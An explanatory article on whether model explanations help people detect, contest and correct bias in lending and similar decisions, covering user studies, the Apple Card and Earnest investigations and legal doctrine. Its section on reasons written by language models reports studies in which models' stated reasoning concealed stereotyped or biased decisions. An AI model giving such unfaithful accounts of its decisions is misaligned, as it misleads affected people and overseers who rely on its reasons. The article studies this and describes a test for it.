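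LIME gives even weaker evidence. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, which seems absurd. Under certain conditions, this proves that the model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to the applicant, though perhaps by too little to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds a few facts that are enough to keep the output almost constant. If these facts conflict with a reason that should decide the case, the model probably made a wrong decision about someone similar, though not necessarily about this applicant.

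Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so such a finding gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal. All of this also assumes that common sense is right, which it often isn't. For example, a lender can properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, however similar they are otherwise, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

The researchers propose three kinds of evidence that would be enough. One is a wrong entry in the file that changes the decision, such as the mistyped debt ratio. They want people to be able to see their recorded data and run the model on corrected values. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly calls counterfactuals an "inefficient tool" for finding errors in data or computation and suggests letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

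Another kind of evidence is information the model doesn't use. A student accused of cheating can show a professor earlier drafts of the essay. The refused loan applicant might have ten years of receipts showing rent paid on time at several addresses, which would answer the concern behind using address as an input.

The remaining kind comes from model multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains ten equally well-supported models, and six would refuse the applicant while four would approve. Four models are wrong if refusal is correct, and six are wrong if approval is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people this figure.

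That is a good reason to review a refusal, but it seems too weak to overturn one on its own. In the example, most of the models lead to a refusal. The models will also give conflicting results for many applicants near any pass mark, and a lender has to set the mark somewhere. The proposal would still be a great improvement on a letter that gives a score of 59 as if it were exact.

The case against explanations is convincing for the methods it covers when people use explanations to prove an error, but weaker when they use them to find one. A counterfactual can still prompt someone to look for the payslips or bank statements that prove the error.

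A decision that is wrong in this sense isn't necessarily discriminatory either. The mistyped debt ratio is an error unrelated to the applicant's group. Conversely, refusing someone in Y may be correct by the lender's standard, because the person's chance of repaying really is below the threshold, even though the formula refuses far more people in Y than another formula would. The researchers deliberately set aside disputes about the lender's standards. Model multiplicity comes closest to connecting the question of whether a decision is wrong with the question of whether it is discriminatory. If several equally good models approve many more people in Y, the lender will find it hard to argue that it had to refuse them.

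### Explaining the gap instead of the person

Explanation methods are more useful for detecting discrimination when they explain the difference between groups. In a weighted formula, each input's contribution to the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages for that input. Between X and Y, income contributes 0.5 × 0 = 0, debts contribute −0.4 × 0 = 0, and time at address contributes 0.25 × (32 − 64) = −8, so time at address accounts for the whole 8-point gap.

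An input contributes to the gap only if the model uses it and the groups differ on it. Income has the largest weight in many comparisons, but it adds nothing to this gap because the groups don't differ on it. If the file also recorded each applicant's first language, it might identify the group almost perfectly but would add nothing to the gap, because the formula doesn't use it.

Blattner and colleagues tested whether tools can find the sources of a gap in models too complex for this calculation. Each tool listed ten inputs as drivers of the gap between minority and other applicants. The researchers then changed the mix of people in the data so that both groups had about the same spread of values for a listed input, ran the model again and recalculated the adverse impact ratio. In the loan example, they would select people from X so that the group had the same spread of months at the address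 as Y. If nothing else differs between the groups, X's approval rate falls from 60 to 42 per cent and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 1. This locates the source of the gap, but refusing more people from X would not be a reasonable remedy.

The table gives the average rise in the ratio, next to the rise from doing the same with inputs picked at random.

| Model | Main driver | One random input | Three main drivers | Three random inputs |
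|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Many decision trees | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

For the complex models, the tools' choices did two to three times as well as random ones. They did only slightly better than random for the small neural network. The simple models have few inputs, so a random choice is more likely to be one that matters.

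When the researchers equalised one input, tools that combined SHAP values with each input's relationship to minority status beat the random choice 98 per cent of the time. Tools that did not account for how much the model used each input beat it only 19 per cent of the time. Some of these remove or alter one input at a time and measure whether the gap shrinks, a method lenders have long used with simpler models. Another picked the inputs that best predicted minority status, which is the same mistake as blaming first language in the loan example.

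These results don't prove that the listed inputs cause the gap. Equalising the number of past bankruptcies, for example, also changes how many people in each group have missed payments, so one "driver" may represent several related facts. Even the best tools agreed on fewer than six of the ten drivers for the complex models, although they agreed more when the researchers grouped similar inputs. Treating all minorities as one group may also have hidden differences among minority groups.

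Knowing which inputs contributed most to a gap was little help in closing it. Two companies recommended dropping those inputs and retraining the model. One attempt reduced the gap but made the predictions much less accurate, and the other lost accuracy without reducing the gap. Retraining probably failed to close the gap because the new models relied on other proxies. If the lender dropped time at address, for example, a new model might put more weight on time in the current job, which could also be shorter in Y.

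Automated searches did better. They try many versions of a model and look for those that predict well with a smaller gap, without first identifying which input causes it. At one pass mark, the original decision-tree models approved about 56 per cent of minority applicants and 78 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.72. The fairest models from three searches approved 10, 11 and 20 percentage points more minority applicants and 2, 0 and 8 points more of the others, giving ratios of about 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. The fairer models were somewhat less accurate, and no single search was best for every model and measure.

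The researchers warn that these were not finished commercial models, which would have gone through more checks for discrimination and probably had smaller gaps to begin with. Still, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter early version of the study, sensibly concludes that with complex models, finding what drives a gap may no longer help to reduce it. Explanations are still useful here, because a lender that wants to defend using time at address must first know that the gap comes from it.

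The early version also mentions a test that needs no explanation. Before a lender starts using a model, a regulator can run it on different made-up populations of applicants and see what gaps appear. For the loan formula, a population in which one group moves more often would expose the problem.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that decides on applications can also write out its reasons, which look much more like a human explanation than a list of attributions does. But the same model generates these reasons, and they may not describe what produced the decision. Researchers can check them by changing a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name, and comparing any change in the decisions with the reasons given.

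In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two early language models ambiguous stories about two people, added some weak evidence, and then swapped the person to whom the evidence applied. The models sometimes chose the same person both times, the one who fitted a stereotype. Their written reasoning reinterpreted the evidence to support the choice and did not mention the stereotype.

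Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), tested language models on hiring. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed between groups by as much as 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's likely race from clues such as the name of a college. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so the size of the bias may have changed, but the newer models' written reasons need the same check.

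If the lender replaced its formula with a language model, it could run every application twice, once with a name common in X and once with a name common in Y. Suppose the model approves 50 of 100 applications under the first set of names and 44 under the second, and writes "short time at address" on most of the refusals. The name changed the decision for at least six applications, even though the address is a believable reason. The test would still miss any disadvantage from the address itself, because both copies of an application contain the same 12 months. The lender would have to compare the approval rates of the real groups to find that disadvantage.

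## Do explanations help people notice and correct bias?

The lender's analysts can compare approval rates because they have everyone's records. A loan officer reviews one file at a time, with the model's score and perhaps an explanation. Many people hope the explanation will let the officer notice when the model is biased and correct it.

Researchers have tested this hope in several ways, and success on one test can be mistaken for success on another. Some studies ask people to rate how fair a model is, but an officer might give the loan formula 2 out of 7 because they dislike computers in general, with no idea what is wrong with it. A harder test is whether the officer can identify the bias, in this case that time at address lowers group Y's scores by an average of 8 points. The test that matters most to applicants is whether officers make fairer decisions. An officer who understands the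 formula perfectly may still fail this test by refusing everyone the formula refuses.

### Ratings depend on what people already believe

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 people to rate a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The researchers trained the model on Florida records from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The model used race as an input, and being African American raised a defendant's predicted risk. About half the participants rated a version trained on adjusted data, and the adjustment removed most of this effect.

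Each participant judged six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. For two of the six, the original model would have reversed its prediction if their recorded race had been different. The explanations came in the four styles that Binns and colleagues had used, but this time software generated them from a real model, so that all four styles described the same predictions.

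People rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and gave lower ratings in cases where race had decided the outcome. Explanations of individual cases brought out this difference better than descriptions of the whole model. The most effective explanations stated what would have changed the prediction, for instance that the software would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been white.

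That statement lowered ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the participants considered using race fair or had no strong view, and they rated the original model no lower than the adjusted one. A few people who saw the adjusted model objected that ignoring race might make it less realistic. The advantage of this style became statistically significant only after the researchers took people's views on race into account, so the experiment is worth repeating.

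Participants in this experiment did not have to find the bias, because the explanation stated it, and their final decisions did not count. For the refused loan applicant, the same style of explanation would mention only 44 more months at the address, which few readers would see as discrimination. Ratings can also rise for poor reasons. For example, accurate but irrelevant detail made Correll and colleagues' bar exam model seem fairer.

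### More overrides, but no better ones

People who think a model is unfair may stop following it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether they do so when its recommendations are wrong. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small payment for every correct answer. Participants also saw an AI system's recommendation for each biography, and eight of the 14 were correct. The other six followed gender stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

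The researchers trained two models that gave the same 14 recommendations for different reasons. One relied on words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". One group of participants saw the job words highlighted by LIME, another saw the gendered words, and a third saw no explanation.

People who saw the job words rated their model's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, and people who saw the gendered words rated theirs 2.54, although the two models made identical mistakes about the same women and men. The ratings reflected which words the models used, so a developer could raise the ratings by training a model to use words that look acceptable, without reducing its errors.

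People who rated the model least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, while those who rated it fairest overrode 31 per cent. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article by Gallaga for the University of Texas, where two of the researchers work, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when they saw gendered words than when they saw job words. But they overrode both correct and wrong recommendations more often. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words, and these differences were not significant. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57 per cent.

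Highlighting the gendered words still reduced one kind of unfairness. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3 per cent of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9 per cent of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. With this highlighting, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because people mistook fewer women, but also more men, for teachers. Highlighting the job words widened the gap.

A more even spread of mistakes helps women professors if recruiters use such labels to decide who sees a job advertisement. But Schoeffer and colleagues stress that people achieved it by shifting errors from one group to another, without getting better at spotting them. This evened out the mistakes only because the AI's own mistakes followed the stereotype that people were reacting against. If a model used information about gender to classify women more accurately, the same reaction would make things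 worse.

### When the bias comes through a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared bias that is visible in the inputs with bias that comes through a proxy. The researchers gave 350 people loan profiles from the lending website Prosper and asked whether each borrower would repay on time. They added either an invented gender or an invented university to each profile. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender.

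The researchers trained models to be biased and picked cases so that the model predicted repayment for three of every five men but only two of every five women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants saw the prediction with a chart of how much each input contributed to it, and the rest saw only the prediction. After participants had judged ten loans, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. Of the participants who saw applicants' universities, some also learned which ones were linked to women. Everyone then judged ten more loans.

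The table shows changes in people's fairness rating of the model and in the same ratio for their own decisions. A fall in the rating means people recognised more unfairness, and a rise in the ratio means they made more equal decisions. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| What people had | Compared with | Rating, gender shown | Ratio, gender shown | Rating, university shown | Ratio, university shown |
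|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | No chart | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Chart and news of the bias | Chart only | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Chart, news of the bias and the link to women's colleges | Chart only | not tested | not tested | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Chart and all the news available | Neither | −1.01 | +0.01 (n.s.) | −0.46 | +0.03 (n.s.) |

The chart helped people recognise the model's bias against women when one of its bars showed gender, but not when one showed university. In both cases people followed the model more closely and their decisions became less equal, even when the chart had helped them notice the bias. They approved about 13 fewer women in every 100 when the profile showed gender and 7 fewer when it showed university, while their approvals of men hardly changed.

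Participants' comments suggest that the charts gave some of them a reason to accept the bias. Without a chart, people who mentioned universities relied on their own opinions of them. With a chart, some adopted the model's rating and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". A loan officer who sees a bar of −9 for time at address could similarly conclude that people who have just moved are unreliable.

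Among people who saw the chart, telling them about both the bias and the women's colleges raised the ratio by 0.16, but this mostly reversed the drop the chart had caused. Their ratio was only 0.03 higher than that of people who received neither the chart nor the information, a difference that could have been due to chance. Giving people the same information without a chart led them to rate the model as less fair but didn't significantly change their decisions.

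People can know that a model is biased without knowing which predictions to reverse. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the prediction was discriminatory. Others forgot which colleges were which. One trusted the model anyway, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

People always received the news in the second half, so practice may explain some of the change. The researchers had also built the data so that women repaid less often than men, so approving more women tended to make people's predictions less accurate. If the model had instead been wrong about women, correcting the bias would have made people's predictions more accurate.

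People's decisions were more equal than the model's in every version of the experiment, including those without explanations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a similar pattern among recruiters reviewing AI recommendations. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, the recruiters' choices from them scored 0.791, and searching by hand scored 0.813. Human review can therefore remove some bias without explanations, so an experiment has to show that explanations help beyond review alone.

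### A chart of the bias itself

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report some benefit from an explanation. They showed a chart of the AI's bias against an ethnic group beside each recommendation, so that people would not have to infer the bias from the inputs.

Researchers recruited 48 non-experts in the US, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, to decide whether to grant candidates parole. Each candidate had a name, a photograph, an age, a sex, an ethnicity and a criminal record. The researchers took the criminal records from the COMPAS data and repeated each one for both sexes and both ethnic groups, so that a candidate's record was unrelated to their sex or ethnicity.

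Everyone made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with both a recommendation and the chart. The order varied. A dashed line on the chart showed how biased the AI was and against whom. Bars showed how much each input contributed to the bias, and a pop-up note described the practical effect. A short video taught people to read the chart.

Participants judged 60.2 per cent of candidates correctly when working alone, 59.4 per cent with advice and 59.8 per cent with advice and the chart. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white ones was 26.6 percentage points alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. Scores on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100 fell from 75.8 alone to 72.8 with advice and 65.2 with advice and the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made people's decisions significantly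 fairer than when they worked alone, but reduced ease of use.

The researchers set the recommendations to be right half the time for each group and generated the chart's bias figures at random, without using a real model. The chart therefore contained nothing that could help anyone spot a wrong recommendation. The researchers write that it is unclear why people became fairer.

### Gaps that shrink by chance

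People probably did not become fairer. They judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap, regardless of which group it favoured, and averaged the sizes. Chance alone makes such gaps larger when there are fewer cases, just as the share of heads in ten coin tosses usually strays further from 50 per cent than the share in a thousand.

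The size of this effect is easy to work out, although the following calculation isn't in the paper. Imagine someone with no bias, who has a 60 per cent chance of being right about any candidate. Working alone, this person judges four Black and four white candidates. The number of correct answers in the two groups will be equal 28 per cent of the time. It will differ by one 44 per cent of the time, by two 21 per cent, by three 6 per cent and by four about 1 per cent. One candidate out of four is 25 percentage points, so the average gap is

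0.44 × 25 + 0.21 × 50 + 0.06 × 75 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 27 points

The same calculation gives a gap of about 19 points for eight candidates in each group and 14 points for sixteen. As a rule of thumb, quadrupling the number of cases halves the gap.

| How people decided | Candidates judged | Average gap for an unbiased person | Racial gap found | Gap found between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
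| With advice | 16 | 19 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and the chart | 32 | 14 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The racial gap fell by 15.5 points between the first row and the last, and chance alone would have lowered it by 13. The study's gaps are slightly smaller than the chance figures throughout, even when people worked alone, so there is no sign of an initial bias for the chart to remove. The balanced advice may have lowered the later gaps a little further, since anyone who always followed it would have been right equally often about each group.

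Prejudice could also appear in denial rates, because someone could be equally accurate about both groups while denying parole to Black candidates more often. The racial gap in denial rates was 27.1 points when people decided alone, 18.8 with advice and 14.4 with the chart. An unbiased person who denies parole about half the time would show similar gaps, of about 27, 20 and 14 points.

The last column of the table also fits this account. The gap between the sexes shrank just as much, even though the chart showed only ethnic bias and nobody told participants that the AI might treat men and women differently. The warning about ethnic bias may have made people more careful about sex too, but we would expect the same result from chance, without any change in behaviour.

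Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection. Before the study, they ran a simulation with synthetic data and found that the different numbers of cases had no significant effect. A simulation would give this result if it let gaps favouring opposite groups cancel out, because the average gap would then be zero for any number of cases. But the study reports absolute gaps, which can't cancel out, and for these the effect of case numbers is nearly as large as the finding. Varying the order of the tasks doesn't remove this effect, because the chart always came with 32 candidates.

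The researchers could check this with their existing data. For each participant, they could pick a balanced set of eight candidates from each way of deciding and compare the gaps again. If the gap with the chart stayed well below 27 points, they could credit the chart with some of the difference.

The results on parole denials and usability should also be read with caution. When people denied parole, they were right 45.3 per cent of the time alone and 62.8 per cent with the chart. But half the candidates had reoffended, so a group that judges about 60 per cent of all candidates correctly must be right in more than half of its denials taken together. The 45.3 per cent figure is probably an average of each person's own percentage, some of which rest on only one or two denials. Boredom may partly explain the fall in usability, because people rated the chart after four times as many cases as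 they had judged alone.

The study is more informative about whether people can read such a chart. After watching the video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 per cent of the time and its direction, meaning whom the AI was biased against, 60 per cent of the time. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, but participants still got the direction wrong in four out of ten answers.

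### When a gap seems justified

People may read a chart correctly and still not think anything is wrong. Groups can have different base rates, meaning that an outcome is actually more common in one group than in another. If people in Y defaulted more often than people in X, an officer might expect the lender to approve a smaller share of them and see nothing unfair in approval rates of 60 per cent for X and 42 per cent for Y.

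In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied how such differences affect judgements of fairness. They asked 85 people, most with some technical background, about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Respondents then rated three versions of a joint system from 1 to 7. The first was 88 per cent accurate for both races, the second was 83 per cent accurate for both, and the third was 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

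Respondents preferred equal accuracy in the joint system when the separate models were equally accurate or when they saw no figures for those models. When the separate models differed by 10 points, respondents tended to give the highest rating to the version that kept the difference. This is surprising, because the version with 88 per cent for both would have raised accuracy for Race B without lowering it for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged the alternatives against the original figures.

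Respondents also considered what caused the difference. When the race with the better results had 3 or 20 times as much training data, no version was a clear favourite. When it had less data, respondents more clearly preferred to keep the difference. They seem to have attributed the gap to a shortage of data in the first case and to a harder medical problem in the second.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about base rates. The researchers thought that showing how common cancer was in each group would confuse people, so they used the accuracy of the separate models instead. Only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the conditions for inclusion, and they judged imaginary patients. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to show loan officers only the gap between 60 and 42 per cent, because they may assume that people in Y are worse borrowers.

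### What to show a loan officer

Attributions for single cases are a poor tool for this job, because they can make decisions less equal even when people notice the bias. A lender that gives officers such charts should therefore also tell them how the groups fare and which inputs act as proxies. For the loan model, a note could read:

> Last year we approved 60 of every 100 applicants from group X and 42 of every 100 from group Y. The formula gives Y lower scores on average because people in Y have moved more recently. Recent movers in Y have repaid as reliably as our other borrowers.

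The last sentence belongs in the note only if the lender has checked that it is true. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a note like this would help officers recognise the bias, but there is no good evidence yet that it would lead to fairer decisions than showing them neither the note nor the chart.

Officers are also limited in what they can do with the note. To raise Y's approval rate to 60 per cent, they would have to reverse 18 of every 58 refusals, and no single file shows which 18. An officer who chose them at random would close the gap but might lend to the wrong people, much as the readers of biographies evened out their mistakes without making fewer of them. The note is more useful if it lists what officers should look for, such as a recent mover's rent receipts. It is even more useful to people who can change the formula, because they can lower the weight on time at address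 for everyone at once.

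## What do regulators and courts need to assign responsibility for bias?

If nobody at the lender lowers the weight on time at address, an applicant from group Y can complain to a regulator or sue. A US disparate impact claim normally has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can then defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that would meet the same need with less harm to the group.

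The claimant can't rely on the approval ratio of 0.70 alone. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the US Supreme Court held that a claim based on statistics fails unless it identifies the policy that causes the disparity. An explanation of the gap between the groups helps the claimant identify that policy, because it traces the gap to time at address. It helps much less with the other questions an investigator has to answer.

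| Question | What an explanation supplies | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there reason to suspect bias? | The inputs that counted against someone | Knowledge that the groups differ on one of them |
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Nothing | Decisions on everyone who applied, by group |
| Which practice causes the gap? | Each input's share of the gap | A test showing that the gap shrinks when the input changes |
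| Is the practice justified? | How much the model relies on the input | Repayment records for each group |
| Could the lender have done better? | Nothing about models it didn't use | Results from alternative models |
| Who is responsible? | Nothing | Records of who chose, tested and approved what |
| What should change? | Where to start looking | Someone with the power to order it, and later tests |

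### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then reported that he had also received much better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

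The department noted that federal law makes lenders explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit, so the bank did not owe these women any reasons. When the department asked, the bank could explain every decision that people had complained about by pointing to facts such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but their credit records often differed, for example because only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

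These explanations accounted for individual decisions, but they couldn't show how the bank treated women in general. The department therefore analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and concluded that there was no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact.

The size of the gap depends on what "equivalent" means. The department used regression, which estimates the gap between groups that remains after holding other facts equal. For the loan formula, the average gap between X and Y is 8 points. Holding income and debt ratio equal leaves it at 8, because the groups have the same averages on both. Holding time at address equal as well reduces it to 0, because any two people with the same three inputs get the same score.

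That last analysis would clear the lender even if time at address did not help predict who repays. It is a good test of whether the lender treats similar people differently, but a poor test of whether the lender should use that input. To test for disparate impact, an analyst should hold equal only the inputs that the lender has separately justified.

The department did not publish its regression or list the characteristics it held equal, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of analysis it did. It had other evidence, including thousands of pages of records and the bank's own programme for preventing discrimination. It also acknowledged that income and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that lenders may still lawfully use them.

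The department blamed poor communication for much of the confusion. Customers had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. In June 2020 Apple and the bank also began giving some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approved. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Better explanations might have prevented the scandal, but they could also have calmed the customers of a bank that did discriminate. The department needed the data on all applicants to determine whether this bank had.

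### Earnest and the missing reasons

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office raised more objections after investigating the student loan company Earnest. Its *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and the terms of a settlement, which the office announced in July 2025. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them.

One of Earnest's models was a scorecard for people refinancing their student loans. Employees had chosen its inputs and weights, so it was about as readable as the loan formula. Until September 2017, one input was the average rate at which former students of the applicant's college defaulted on their loans. According to the office, this input made the scorecard more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Like time at address, the default rate does not record race but can act as a proxy for it.

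The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required someone to certify in writing to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate. Earnest later built a model for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce decisions from the refinancing business. If those decisions were biased, the new model would have learned the bias.

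When Earnest's employees refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons for the refusal letter from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out facts about education that the models used, such as the college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked another one. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that result.

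An applicant refused largely because of their college could therefore have received a letter giving a different reason. An accurate letter would not have proved discrimination, but a graduate of a historically Black college who read "default rate at your college" would have had good reason to ask questions. In the Apple Card case, poor explanations made people suspicious of a bank that the regulator later cleared. If the allegations against Earnest are true, its letters left out information that should have made applicants suspicious.

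The investigators also found evidence they could not have got from any model explanation. Until 2018, loan staff could override the models, with no written policy on when to do so or how to record it. Staff discussed one another's biases in internal messages. An attribution for the model's score would have been irrelevant to any applicant whose result depended on an override.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the college default rate and school rank, test its models every year and use interpretable models for credit decisions. It also paid $2.5 million to the state (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general may pass some of this on to consumers but doesn't have to, so a person who was wrongly refused credit may get nothing.

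### When secrecy counts against the defendant

Earnest's applicants could not have known which input to complain about. European courts developed a partial solution to this problem long before anyone used machine learning to assess applicants.

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements based on factors such as training, length of service and mobility. A union examined the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85 per cent more than the women on average. Because employees saw only their total pay, no woman could tell which supplement had left her earning less. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it isn't discriminating.

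The women in *Danfoss* could not tell how their pay was set, but they did not need that explanation to bring their claim. Once figures showed that women earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. The court reasoned that the women would otherwise have had no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, had no such figures. A German company twice rejected her application for a software job without interviewing her or giving a reason, and she suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that she had no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else or how it had chosen them. But a national court could treat a complete refusal to give information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.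 It could also consider that she was qualified for the job and had not been interviewed. Germany's Federal Labour Court nevertheless dismissed her claim in 2013.

Secrecy alone is weak evidence of discrimination, but together with a gap between groups it can decide a case. EU equality directives now generally require a defendant to disprove discrimination once the claimant has established facts that suggest it. The directive on race covers services offered to the public as well as jobs. The reasoning in *Danfoss* and *Meister* fits a lender that can't explain its own model, although neither case involved an algorithm. If the invented lender published its formula, it couldn't be accused of secrecy, but it would have to defend the formula itself.

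### Explaining a rule and defending it

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints about models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can understand its rules, and nonintuitive if people understand its rules but can't see why they make sense. Explanation methods address inscrutability, but addressing nonintuitiveness requires an account of why the model has those rules, which isn't in the model.

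People often come up with their own reasons for a model's rule. A loan officer who learns that recent movers lose points may assume that they lead unsettled lives and miss bills, and find the rule reasonable. Selbst and Barocas warn against relying on this kind of intuition. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so a rule that seems strange may be sound. A believable explanation also doesn't guarantee that a rule is fair.

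They want developers to document the choices they made while building a model. For the loan formula, the file should show why the lender decided to predict missed payments instead of, say, total losses, and whether its past borrowers resembled its present applicants. It should also show what other inputs the lender considered and why it set the pass mark at 60. Earnest's scorecard was easy to read, but the attorney general's office alleged that the company had no firm procedure for deciding whether an input would predict default.

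These records also matter in the search for a less discriminatory alternative. If they show that the developer built the equally accurate formula that halves the gap between X and Y, and that a manager rejected it to save a week's work, the lender will struggle to defend its choice. If they show that nobody looked for an alternative, a claimant will have to build one, which requires the lender's data.

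Developers can write documentation to please an auditor, for example by inventing a respectable reason for an input they chose for a bad one. Dated records of rejected versions and test results are harder to fake than a statement of reasons, so investigators should ask for those records first.

### A duty to explain without liability for bias

In the US, one federal regulation, Regulation B, used to cover both the duty to give reasons and liability for unintended bias. From 1977, it stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The CFPB's new rule replaced that statement with its opposite from 21 July 2026, but did not change the requirements for refusal notices.

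A lender must therefore still give the refused applicant "length of residence" as a reason if it is a principal one. But on the CFPB's reading, the applicant cannot bring a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act solely because the input shuts out group Y and does little to predict repayment; they would have to show intent. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out that lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking input as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

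Intent is hard to find in a model that software has fitted to past records. A lender may use applicants' addresses without meaning to exclude anyone, and if it never tests the model, it doesn't know about the harm. If it does test, finds a gap in outcomes between groups and keeps using addresses because doing so is profitable, it knows about the harm but still may not have intended it. Removing liability for discriminatory effects therefore removes one of the main reasons to test.

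The CFPB's stated reason is that the regulation must match the words of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that the Supreme Court relied on the same words when it recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971. It adds that Congress had that ruling in mind when it passed the credit act, and later amended the act several times without objecting to the effects test.

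The test for resolving the dispute comes from *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the mindset of the people acting, and if covering it fits the law's purpose. The CFPB reads the credit act as being about intent, as did the Justice Department in a June 2026 opinion. Judges may disagree, because a 2024 Supreme Court ruling ended their obligation to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

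They will probably get the chance. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the act and that the CFPB did not deal properly with objections to it. The CFPB had received more than 60,000 comments in only 32 days. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups are challenging the same changes in federal court in Massachusetts, in the October suit that Rouzer describes.

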